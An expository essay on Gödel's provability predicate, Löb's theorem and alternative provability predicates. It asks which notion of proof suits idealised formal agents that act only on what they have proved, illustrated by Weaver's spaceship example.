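# Is Gödel's provability predicate the right notion of proof for formal agents that reason about their own proofs?

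## Gödel's provability predicate, Löb's theorem and agents that act on proofs

A provability predicate is a formula of a mathematical theory that expresses the claim "this sentence has a proof in the theory". Kurt Gödel built the first one in 1931 while proving his incompleteness theorems, and it remains the standard way to state facts about a theory's proofs within the theory itself. It differs in one respect from the everyday idea of proof, where knowing that a correct proof of a claim exists is enough to accept the claim. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory such as ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this principle in general. It proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it also proves A.

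Mathematicians can accept this because they can step outside any given theory and judge it, but an idealised program that acts only on what it has proved in a stated theory cannot. It may need to reason about proofs it hasn't examined, such as one reported by another program or one it expects to find later. If it uses Gödel's predicate to do so, Löb's theorem prevents it from drawing conclusions that any outside observer would draw. Logicians and AI researchers have therefore asked whether another notion of proof would suit such a program better. The answer depends on how Gödel's notion works and which of its features Löb's argument relies on.

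### Proofs as numbers

A formal theory T is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) presents PA as seven axioms plus induction. Three of the seven govern the successor function, which takes each number to the next: 0 is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, and every number other than 0 is a successor. Two more define addition and two define multiplication. These seven are enough for any particular calculation but too weak to prove that x + y always equals y + x. PA also has an induction axiom for each formula P: if P holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then P holds for every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether a given formula is one of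 them.

A proof in T is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Oberhoff's checker for such texts takes a few lines of pseudocode. It rejects a text if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, or if the last line differs from the sentence in question, and accepts it otherwise. Gödel had no programming languages to appeal to, and he needed 46 definitions over four pages to show that proofs can be checked mechanically.

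The language of arithmetic has terms only for numbers, so Gödel encoded texts as numbers. His scheme encoded each text as a product of prime powers. Oberhoff describes a simpler one, in which the k symbols of the theory's alphabet serve as digits in base k, much as hexadecimal uses the letters A to F as digits. Every proof is then a (very large) number. Any scheme works for what follows, as long as a program can convert texts to numbers and back.

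Write p : A for "the number p codes a proof of A in T". For any particular p and A the checker settles whether this holds, and T can match the checker. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, states the fact precisely: when p codes a proof of A, T proves the arithmetical sentence p : A, and when p does not, T proves the negation of that sentence. Gödel's provability predicate puts a quantifier in front of the relation:

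□A means: there is a number p such that p : A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the same definition. Strictly speaking, □ applies to the code number of A, though the notation doesn't show this. If ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, the consistency sentence Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥.

Much confusion comes from treating "T proves A" and "□A" as the same thing. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) separates them. "PA proves A" is a claim, made from outside the theory, that a finite proof exists. □A is a sentence of arithmetic, which can appear as a line in a PA proof. Over the ordinary numbers, □A is true exactly when T proves A. The two differ when □A is a hypothesis in T, because its consequences must then be derived without a specific proof of A to inspect.

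### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

PA's axioms do not determine exactly what a number is, so "there is a p" does not guarantee a number that an agent could run the checker on, read off as a proof, and use to accept A.

A model of PA is any structure in which all its axioms hold. The intended model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, the standard numbers, and nothing else. Other models contain these and more. To see why, give a name c to a new element and add to PA the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2", without end. Any finite batch of these holds in the ordinary numbers if c is large enough, and a basic theorem of logic (compactness) then guarantees a model in which all of them hold together. In that model c is a non-standard number. It has a successor, a predecessor, a double and a half, like any other number, so it brings company:

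```
0  1  2  3 ...     ... c-2  c-1  c  c+1  c+2 ...     ... 2c-1  2c  2c+1 ...
   standard                              non-standard
```

Each non-standard block runs endlessly in both directions, like the integers. nLab's *nonstandard model of arithmetic* describes the blocks as densely ordered, with no first or last. For example, half of c is in an earlier block than c, and one and a half times c is in a block between those of c and 2c. No formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the standard numbers. Such a formula would hold of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it held of n, so by induction it would hold of every number, including the non-standard ones.

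The relation p : A is a formula of arithmetic, so it may hold of a non-standard p. *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* (Pruss, 2025) shows that if PA is consistent, it has a model containing a number that satisfies the formula for encoding a proof of a contradiction from PA's axioms. The mathematics blogger Yan Sheng explains that this number is non-standard and the "proof" it encodes has non-standard length, so it is not an actual proof, and that for each standard n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. In such a model □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false. Since all of PA's axioms hold there, PA cannot prove □⊥ → ⊥.

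An agent that reasons in PA from □A alone must allow that the proof p whose existence □A asserts may be an object no computer could print. Some models of PA contain such a "proof" of a contradiction. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is quickest to prove from Löb's theorem.

### Löb's theorem, line by line

Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem using a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Such a sentence could be provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false, and neither assumption leads to an obvious contradiction. Löb answered Henkin's question in 1955 with a theorem that applies to far more than this one sentence.

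Self-reference enters through the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x), there is a sentence B such that T proves B ↔ C(the code of B), so B is equivalent to the statement that B itself has property C. This is possible in arithmetic for the same reason that a program can print its own source code.

Löb's argument needs three further facts about □, called the derivability conditions. Löb obtained them by simplifying a set that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had published in 1939.

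- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* explains why the three conditions hold. For D1, if A has a proof, some standard number p codes it. T proves p : A by calculation, and so proves that such a p exists. For D2, a proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line by modus ponens (the rule that yields B from A and A → B), and T proves that this construction always works. D3 formalizes the reasoning behind D1 within T, and proving it takes about a dozen pages of tedious coding. D1 and D3 are easy to confuse, but D1 starts from an actual proof of A, whereas D3 is a theorem that takes an arbitrary □A as its hypothesis, and there may be no proof at hand.

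Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. Its proof resembles Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what it says holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is S itself. So S is true, and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it has no formula for "is true". It does have a formula for "is provable", which Löb's proof uses instead. The proof needs to go from provable to true only once, and the hypothesis □A → A supplies that step.

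So suppose T proves □A → A. Every line below is a theorem of T.

1. S ↔ (□S → A). The diagonal lemma supplies S, for the formula "if x is provable, then A".
2. S → (□S → A). This is one half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)). From line 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → A). From line 3 by D2.
5. □S → (□□S → □A). From line 4 by D2 again.
6. □S → □□S. This is D3.
7. □S → □A. From lines 5 and 6 by propositional logic.
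8. □A → A. This is the hypothesis of the theorem.
9. □S → A. From lines 7 and 8.
10. S. From line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □S. From line 10 by D1.
12. A. From lines 9 and 11.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question by showing that a sentence H that asserts its own provability is provable. If T proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, and so, by Löb's theorem, it proves H.

Löb's theorem limits self-trust. Logicians call the collection of all sentences □A → A, one for each A, the soundness schema (or local reflection). When T already proves A, it proves □A → A trivially, since anything implies a theorem. Löb's theorem shows that there are no other cases. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. If PA could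 prove even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, then PA would prove the hypothesis itself and so have a false theorem.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is a contradiction. Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. So a consistent theory that satisfies D1 to D3 cannot prove its own consistency sentence. If T is sound, it remains sound when Con(T) is added as an axiom. But the enlarged theory has its own proof relation and its own box, and Löb's theorem applies to that box too.

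T can also carry out Löb's argument within itself, which yields the theorem □(□A → A) → □A. Adding this principle to the basic logic of □ gives the system GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is complete, meaning that it yields every general principle about □ that PA proves and that is expressible using only □ and propositional connectives. PA therefore contains no overlooked principle of this form that would give an agent designer a better kind of self-trust.

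The argument also does not depend on the details of Gödel's formula, because it applies to any formula that satisfies D1 to D3. Some of these formulas have little to do with proof, such as "x codes a sentence", an example from the textbook chapter. D3 is also stronger than necessary, since *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) derives a variant of Löb's theorem from weaker forms of it.

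Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, goes further and reads □ as "the agent believes" or "the agent knows". The standard logics of knowledge contain counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, plus the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the sentence S from line 1 is added to such a logic, the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions. Ahrenbach concludes that the standard logics are unfit for agents capable of self-reference. That is right if the agent can form S, but it is no objection to the logics themselves, because their languages do not contain S. Ahrenbach replies that they already admit self-reference when they define common knowledge ("A holds, and everybody knows this very sentence"). The reply is weak because the sentence occurs only positively in that definition, whereas S occurs in the antecedent of a conditional, and the usual logics of common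 knowledge are consistent. Agents that reason in arithmetic cannot avoid S, however, since the diagonal lemma produces it whether or not the designer wants it.

### The formal agent and the spaceship

A formal agent is an idealised program that takes an action only when it has a proof, in its own theory T, of a sentence that licenses the action. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes such a machine in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), where it reasons within a fixed system and may perform a certain action once it has verified a certain sentence. Most of the paper's cases come from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on programs that build other programs. The design is attractive because, if every theorem of T is true, the agent acts only when a licensing sentence is true. The drawback is that the agent cannot act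 without a proof, however good its other reasons are.

Weaver gave the standard illustration in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. An agent is to build a spaceship, but only once it is sure that the ship will not blow up. It has an idea for a proof of safety, but the details are extremely tedious, so it writes a program to fill them in and verify the result. It also proves that the program works correctly. The program reports success. Let A be the sentence "the ship will not blow up". The agent can now prove □A, but it must prove A before it can build the ship. To get from □A to A, it needs □A → A, an instance of the soundness schema. So the agent knows that a proof of safety exists but cannot conclude that the ship is safe. It has to check the proof itself, line by line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

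In this story T does prove A, since the program found a proof, and T therefore proves □A → A as well. But this doesn't help an agent that has yet to find a proof of the conditional. There is probably no shortcut, because the twelve lines above convert any proof of □A → A into a proof of A, so a short proof of the conditional would give a fairly short proof of A. Levine lists the number of extra symbols this conversion adds as an open problem.

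Weaver's paper describes two versions of the predicament. In the first, "naturalistic trust", the machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and raises an alert when it has proved the licensing sentence. Nothing the assistant reports, short of the full proof, allows the machine to act. In the second, "reflective trust", the machine has no assistant, but it has a short proof that a certain algorithm would output a proof of A. The proof of A itself would be astronomically long, so checking it line by line would be impossible rather than merely a waste of time.

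The obvious repair is to keep the logic and let □A license every action that A licenses. The agent still does not infer A from □A, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle, and the agent can build the spaceship. Weaver proposes this repair himself, then shows how far it falls short.

Suppose the agent can prove that if the Riemann hypothesis is true then the ship is safe, and that if it is false then a proof of the ship's safety exists. The agent can then prove A ∨ □A, where A is the statement that the ship is safe. A proof of either half would permit it to build the ship, but it can prove neither, so it may not build. Weaver credits the basic form of this example to Cameron Freer.

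Quantifiers cause a worse failure. Suppose the licence requires A(n) to hold for every number n, and the agent has proved that each A(n) is provable, that is, ∀n □A(n). We would like ∀n A(n) to be a theorem of T whenever this happens. This property is weaker than uniform soundness, which is the implication from the provability of every case to the truth of every case. Weaver gives a short argument that no consistent theory containing PA can have even the weaker property. Let A(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and reason inside T about any n. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). So T proves ∀n □A(n). But ∀n A(n) is Con(T), which T cannot prove. The second case looks absurd to anyone who believes that T is consistent, but T cannot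 exclude it, as the models with phantom proofs show.

A cruder repair would let the agent act on a sentence as if every □ in it had been deleted. Weaver shows with one example that this fails. PA proves □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), the statement that if PA proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Deleting the boxes gives Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent.

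Even where the wider licence works, accepting □A in place of A is reasonable only if the agent's theory proves only true claims about which proofs exist, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Suppose A is the claim that the ship's controller never reaches a failing state, which one bad step would refute. If a consistent theory containing PA proves A, then A is true, because otherwise the theory could verify the bad step by calculation and would contradict itself. Consistency is therefore enough to keep the ship safe under the strict licence. It is not enough under the wider one, as the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) shows. This theory is consistent if PA is, since PA does not then prove Con(PA). But it proves that PA is inconsistent, hence that it is inconsistent itself, hence □A for every A. An agent reasoning in it may therefore build any ship under the wider licence, although the strict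 licence would still restrict it to safe ones.

### Three kinds of trust

The examples group together abilities that a designer might want separately, and an alternative to Gödel's predicate may provide one of them without the others.

The most modest ability, using a proof that the agent holds, causes no problem. For any particular number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of A, then A" (explicit soundness), because T can carry out the checker's computation on p. If the assistant in Weaver's story sends its proof instead of an alert, the machine can verify the proof and act. However, an astronomically long proof would take too long to verify.

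A designer may also want the agent to use the fact that a proof exists without having the proof itself. In the spaceship example, the agent has □A for one known sentence A, but no specific proof p of A. It therefore needs a single instance of the soundness schema, □A → A, or a substitute such as the wider licence.

The most ambitious ability is to trust all future proofs. An agent that leaves its theorem prover running overnight with authority to act, or that approves a successor agent, must commit to trusting proofs before anyone knows which sentences they will prove. It needs the soundness schema for every sentence that might become relevant, and often uniform soundness, because it may be authorizing every future step at once. It cannot state this commitment as the single sentence "everything provable in T is true", because the language of arithmetic has no truth predicate. *The Unprovability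 of Consistency* derives this fact, Alfred Tarski's theorem, from Löb's theorem. If there were a formula W for which T proved W(A) ↔ A for every sentence A, W would satisfy D1 to D3, and by Löb's theorem T would prove every sentence. Adding the whole soundness schema for T to T as new axioms lets an agent that reasons in the larger theory rely on any future proof in T, but not on future proofs in the larger theory.

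When Muehlhauser asked Weaver how much this work matters for real machines, Weaver agreed that it was "very theoretical" and far from current methods of building software. Some researchers have since moved away from strict proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, recall that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for agents that must prove their actions good, and they study agents that maximise expected utility instead. Levine, by contrast, presents programs that act on proofs about one another as an open field for mathematicians, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem to get such programs to cooperate. The theorem helps in that setting, which is another reason to ask what produces it.

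Weaver thought a principled way of widening the agent's licence was missing, and he looked for one in a different concept, assertibility, which concerns what one may affirm on conclusive grounds. There are other places to intervene, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows three features that might cause the trouble for an agent that reasons about its own proofs. First, the predicate □ refers to one fixed theory T. Lines 3 to 7 put boxes inside boxes, which works because the inner and outer boxes both mean provability in T. Second, the predicate asserts only that some p exists, without giving one. This lets in non-standard numbers and distinguishes the spaceship case from the harmless case in which the agent has the proof in hand. Third, line 8 requires that provability imply truth, and without this requirement the argument gets no further than □S → □A.

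## Other formulas for provability in the same theory

Löb's proof uses nothing about □ except D1, D2 and D3. A formula that is true of exactly the theorems of T, but lacks one of these properties, would escape the proof, and such formulas are easy to write down. From here on, let T be a consistent theory that contains PA. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a very simple example, written □′ here:

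□′A means: □A, and A is not the sentence 0 = 1.

Since T is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so □ and □′ are true of the same sentences. T easily proves ¬□′(0 = 1), because the definition of □′ explicitly excludes 0 = 1, but it cannot prove ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). So T cannot prove that the two formulas are equivalent.

□′ lacks D2. T proves 0 = 2 → 0 = 1, so by D1 it proves □′(0 = 2 → 0 = 1). If D2 held for □′, T could prove that □′(0 = 2) implies □′(0 = 1), and hence that 0 = 2 has no proof. Since any proof of 0 = 1 extends in a few lines to a proof of 0 = 2, T could then prove that 0 = 1 has no proof either, and so would prove Con(T) after all. An agent that reasons with □′ can therefore prove its consistency statement, but it may know □′(A → B) and □′A and still be unable to conclude □′B.

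Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, call a predicate external if it merely identifies the right sentences, and internal if T can also derive the rules of deduction for it, as D1 to D3 require. They work in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, where an axiom about computable functions gives them an external predicate with almost no work. That is enough for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem but not for Löb's theorem, which fails for Andrzej Mostowski's predicate, an external predicate closely related to □′. To get an internal predicate, they had to define proofs explicitly as lists of formulas. They verified D1 and D2 for this definition and left D3 for later, but they obtained Löb's theorem using a predicate that Lawrence Paulson had already verified in another proof checker, Isabelle.

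### Rosser's predicate

J. Barkley Rosser devised a subtler formula in 1936, in order to strengthen Gödel's first theorem. Kurahashi (2019), in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, defines it in this way:

□ᴿA means: there is a number p such that p : A, and no number z up to p satisfies z : ¬A.

In words, A has a proof, and no refutation of A comes earlier in the numbering. If the theory is consistent, the extra clause doesn't change which sentences satisfy the formula, because no theorem has a refutation. D1 also holds, because given an actual proof p of A, T can prove case by case that none of the finitely many numbers up to p codes a proof of ¬A.

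PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥. Let q be the code of an actual proof of ¬⊥, and suppose, working in PA, that □ᴿ⊥ holds. Then some p codes a proof of ⊥, and no number up to p codes a proof of ¬⊥. Since q codes a proof of ¬⊥, p must be smaller than q. But only finitely many numbers are smaller than q, and PA can check that each of them fails to code a proof of ⊥, so □ᴿ⊥ is false. In the models of PA that contain a phantom proof of a contradiction, the phantom is larger than every standard number, including q, so it doesn't make □ᴿ⊥ true.

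The same argument shows that whenever T refutes A, PA proves ¬□ᴿA. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, isolate this property, called Rosser's property, in the proof checker Lean. They require D1 of every provability predicate and treat D2, D3 and Rosser's property as optional. Popescu and Traytel (2026) also take this abstract approach, in Isabelle, in *An Abstract Formalization of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. The consistency statement follows in one step from Rosser's property, but D2 and D3 make it unprovable.

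Rosser's predicate also changes the answer to Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability, which Löb answered for Gödel's formula. T refutes both ⊥ and □ᴿ⊥, so it proves ⊥ ↔ □ᴿ⊥, which makes 0 = 1 such a sentence. *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) recounts how Georg Kreisel had noticed in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula. He built one provability predicate with a provable sentence of this kind and another with an unprovable one.

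### Which condition fails, and whether the coding decides it

Since T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥ and D1 holds, Löb's theorem implies that □ᴿ cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. D2 could plausibly fail. Suppose A → B and A each have a proof with a smaller code than any refutation. Joining these proofs gives a proof of B with a larger code, and T may be unable to rule out a proof of ¬B with a smaller code than that. D3 could plausibly fail for a similar reason. A proof of □ᴿA will usually have a much larger code than the proof of A, so there may be a proof of ¬□ᴿA with a smaller code.

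Logicians often say that whether a Rosser predicate satisfies D2 or D3 depends on details of the coding, and the results that Kurahashi collects support this. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found Rosser predicates that satisfy neither condition. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and separately Toshiyasu Arai, found some that satisfy D2. Arai also found some that satisfy D3.

The dependence on "details of the coding" is more delicate than a dependence on how texts are turned into numbers. Kurahashi constructs his own D2 and D3 examples under a strict definition. The relation p : A may vary, but PA must prove that it yields the same theorems as Gödel's relation, and the two relations must agree on every standard number. His predicates therefore compare the same actual proofs in the same order, and can differ only in how they treat non-standard numbers, that is, in what PA can prove about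 the order of proofs. For the Rosser predicate built directly on Gödel's relation, Montagna showed that T does not prove D2 as one general statement about all sentences, but this leaves the individual instances open.

Even the meaning of "consistent" depends on such details. For Gödel's predicate, PA proves that "0 = 1 has no proof" is equivalent to "no sentence has a proof together with its negation". For Rosser predicates, this equivalence may not be provable, because of double negation. □ᴿA requires a proof of A with no earlier proof of ¬A, while □ᴿ¬A requires a proof of ¬A with no earlier proof of ¬¬A, which is a different formula from A. Arai's version first simplifies double negations, so □ᴿA and □ᴿ¬A exclude each other, because the proof with the smaller code disqualifies the other. Without that step, the exclusion may be unprovable. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles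 for the second incompleteness theorem* cites a Rosser predicate for which T cannot prove □ᴿA → ¬□ᴿ¬A for every A, although T proves ¬□ᴿ⊥.

Keeping D2 seems better for an agent than keeping D3, since it preserves modus ponens for proofs that the agent has not seen. But Kurahashi shows that a Rosser predicate that satisfies D2 in its general form loses another property besides D3. With Gödel's predicate, if T proves ∀n A(n), it also proves ∀n □A(n). This can fail with such a Rosser predicate, so for some plans an agent using it could prove that every step is safe but could not prove that every step is provably safe in Rosser's sense.

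### Feferman's description of the axioms

Solomon Feferman took another route in 1960. He left the notion of proof alone and changed the description of the axioms. PA has infinitely many axioms, so a formula for provability in PA must contain a formula for "x is an axiom of PA", and more than one formula will do. Let PA_n be the finite batch of PA's axioms with codes up to n. Feferman's description, which *The Absorption Law, or How to Kreisel a Hilbert-Bernays-Löb* (2018) states in full, amounts to this:

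a is an axiom* if, for some n, a belongs to PA_n and PA_n is consistent.

□*A means that A has a proof from axioms*. If PA is consistent, then every batch is consistent, so the axioms* are exactly the axioms. For each particular axiom, PA can prove that it is an axiom*. This is because PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, though not for all its sentences at once, and it can use these partial definitions to prove that any given PA_n is consistent. But PA cannot prove the single statement that all the batches are consistent, since this would imply Con(PA).

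PA nevertheless proves ¬□*⊥. A proof of ⊥ from axioms* would use finitely many of them, each belonging to some consistent batch. Larger batches contain smaller ones, so the largest of these batches would contain every axiom in the proof. That batch would then be consistent and prove ⊥, which is impossible.

This predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3, because □*A is harder to verify than □A. A single number p can confirm □A by calculation, but confirming □*A also requires showing that some batch is consistent, which is a claim about all numbers. According to *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026), Feferman proved that every predicate built from a description of the axioms satisfies D1 and D2. He also showed that PA proves, for each such predicate, that any true sentence of the form "some number passes this check" satisfies the predicate.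 D3 follows when the predicate itself has that form, which is true of Gödel's predicate but not of Feferman's.

In the spaceship example, the program's report gives the agent □A but not □*A, because the agent hasn't seen which axioms the proof used. PA cannot prove □A → □*A in general, since the case A = ⊥ would yield Con(PA).

If the program also certifies that its proof used only axioms from one fixed batch PA_n, however, the agent can conclude A. This is because, for any given n and A, PA proves "if A follows from PA_n, then A", again by partial definitions of truth. *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi 2019) uses the case with no axioms, and a finite batch reduces to that case if we treat the batch as a hypothesis. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because PA_n proves less than PA. The result helps an agent that can limit the program's axioms in advance, but it doesn't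 justify trusting PA in general.

Feferman's method also shows that the meaning of "the consistency of PA" depends on which formula expresses provability. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) reports that he could modify a given provability predicate to obtain others for the same theory, some with strictly weaker consistency statements and some with strictly stronger ones.

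### Montague's theorem

A consistency statement is only one instance of the soundness schema, the case □⊥ → ⊥. Richard Montague published an argument in 1963 that no formula provides the whole schema. Let P be any formula with one free variable. Assume that D1 holds for P, so that T proves P(A) whenever it proves A, and assume that T proves P(A) → A for every sentence A.

1. G ↔ ¬P(G). The diagonal lemma supplies G.
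2. P(G) → G. This is an instance of the schema.
3. G. If P(G) held, line 2 would give G, and line 1 would then give ¬P(G). So ¬P(G) holds, and line 1 gives G.
4. P(G). From line 3 by D1. This contradicts lines 1 and 3.

So T is inconsistent. The argument uses neither D2 nor D3, so it applies to □′, □ᴿ and □* as well as to □. Giving up D1 would block the argument, but an agent without D1 could prove a sentence and fail to prove that the sentence has a proof. A theory that adopts the soundness schema for a weaker theory is in this position, because it proves sentences to which the weaker theory's □ does not apply.

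T proves more instances of the schema for the deviant predicates than for Gödel's. It proves □ᴿA → A whenever it proves A, and also whenever it refutes A, since it then proves ¬□ᴿA. With Gödel's predicate, T proves the conditional only when it proves A. The extra instances help an agent very little. The agent in the spaceship story could have its program look for earlier refutations too, and so learn □ᴿA. It would still need □ᴿA → A, and the obvious proofs of this conditional start from a proof or a refutation of A. Finding one is the work the agent hoped to avoid.

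Montague's argument rules out only the whole schema, so a designer can still tailor P to a single sentence A, but this doesn't help the agent. Let P(x) mean "□x, and if x is A, then A is true". T can express this for a single A without a general definition of truth, and it trivially proves P(A) → A. But when the agent learns that a proof of A exists, it learns only □A. To get from □A to P(A), it would have to prove □A → P(A), which together with P(A) → A yields □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves both conditionals only if it already proves A. If it doesn't, the conditional it cannot prove for this P is □A → P(A).

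### Willard's self-verifying theories

In work that began in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard kept a natural proof predicate and weakened the theory. His theories take subtraction and division as basic operations because these never produce a number larger than their inputs. They can express "z is the product of x and y" but do not prove that every two numbers have a product. Some can prove their own consistency with respect to semantic tableaux, a proof method that doesn't use modus ponens. A theory of this kind that proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs, which use modus ponens, cannot even prove that every number has a successor.

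The missing facts matter because codes of proofs grow quickly. If symbols serve as digits, joining a proof of m digits to one of n digits gives a text of about m + n digits, and its code is roughly the product of the two codes. A theory that cannot prove that products exist therefore cannot show in general that the joined proof exists. D2 requires that proofs can always be combined in this way, and the usual proof of D3 needs even larger numbers.

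Willard's theories prove their own consistency in one line, because each contains a self-referential axiom stating that the theory is consistent. His achievement was to show that the theories remain consistent with this axiom included. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem.

Weakness alone does not enable a theory to prove its own consistency. A. Bezboruah and John Shepherdson showed in 1976 that PA⁻, which has the basic laws of addition and multiplication but no induction, does not prove the consistency of any theory, given certain assumptions about how consistency is expressed. Kreisel held that such results are not meaningful for so weak a theory, but Visser rejects this objection in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026). Whether a theory can prove consistency also depends on the method of proof considered. According to *Current research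 on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), some theories prove that no contradiction arises by proofs without the cut rule, a generalisation of modus ponens, if the claim covers only a definable initial part of the numbers.

Willard's theories would limit what a formal agent could prove about programs. If the agent's theory cannot prove that n × n always exists, the agent cannot prove in general that a program set to run for n × n steps will finish. The agent also would not gain the soundness schema, because Montague's argument applies to any theory that has D1 and the diagonal lemma.

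### Which formula expresses provability

Critics usually object that Rosser's and Feferman's predicates do not express provability, so the theory does not really prove its own consistency. The content of the two consistency statements supports this objection. Let q now be the smallest code of a proof of ¬⊥. PA proves that □ᴿ⊥ holds exactly when some number below q codes a proof of ⊥. Rosser's consistency statement can therefore be verified by a finite check, and an inconsistent theory would pass that check if its contradictions all had long enough proofs. Feferman's statement, ¬□*⊥, would also be true if PA were inconsistent, because the axioms* would then shrink to a consistent initial batch.

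An outside observer who believes that T is consistent knows that the deviant formulas hold of exactly the sentences T proves. The agent cannot use this knowledge, because it amounts to Con(T). A forum post, *Relativized Definitions as a Method to Sidestep the Löbian Obstacle*, tries to have PA itself verify that the new predicate matches the old one, under conditions weaker than provable equivalence. The new predicate should imply the old one and satisfy the clauses that define the old one (for provability, that it covers the axioms and is closed under the rules). The post illustrates this in a theory without induction, where the two conditions do not guarantee equivalence. It then sketches a version for PA and notes that a technical obstacle may defeat it.

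Induction is one obstacle. If PA proves that the new predicate covers all axioms and is closed under all rules, then PA also proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that it covers every theorem. The two predicates are then provably equivalent, so a consistency proof for the new one is also a proof of Con(PA).

Defenders of deviant predicates can reply that Gödel's formula needs an interpretation too. Sergei Artemov's *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) points out that reading the sentence Con(PA) as the consistency of PA is an unstated extra assumption. In a non-standard model the sentence also covers codes that correspond to no actual proof, so it is stronger than the claim that no real proof contains a contradiction. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen has raised the related question of whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of provability or just one convenient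 way of formalizing it, which Grobner treats as central.

Some logicians settle the matter by definition. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) calls a predicate standard if it satisfies D1 to D3, and Oberhoff uses the same conditions to exclude Rosser's predicate. The definition does not explain why these conditions should be the test. The formula "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three, so satisfying them is not enough to express provability. The older conditions of Hilbert and Bernays admit some Rosser predicates, since Kurahashi constructs ones that satisfy them and for which PA proves ¬□ᴿ⊥.

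A better reason to prefer Gödel's formula is that we can argue informally that it describes T's theorems without assuming that T is consistent. The argument goes through the definition of a proof clause by clause, checking that one part of the formula expresses that a line is an axiom and another that it follows by a rule. The corresponding argument for Rosser's or Feferman's formula has to assume that T is consistent, because otherwise the formula may leave out some of T's theorems. Someone who already trusts T can use any of these formulas to describe its theorems, but an agent looking for grounds to trust T cannot get them from a consistency statement whose interpretation assumes that T is consistent.

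## Provable in some theory or other

Gödel's predicate and its variants each refer to a single fixed theory. When mathematicians call a claim provable, they mean that an acceptable proof exists, and they usually don't say which axioms it may use. One way to imitate this is to quantify over theories as well as proofs, so that A is provable if some theory proves A. The meaning of this definition depends on which theories are allowed.

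If a proof in any theory counts, then every sentence is provable, because any sentence A can be taken as an axiom and PA + A proves A in one line. The agent in the spaceship story could immediately show that some theory proves the ship is safe and that some theory proves it will explode.

### Consistent theories and true theories

Suppose only consistent extensions of PA count. If PA refutes A, none of them proves A. Otherwise, PA + A is consistent and proves A. So "some consistent extension of PA proves A" means only that PA does not refute A, or ¬□¬A in symbols.

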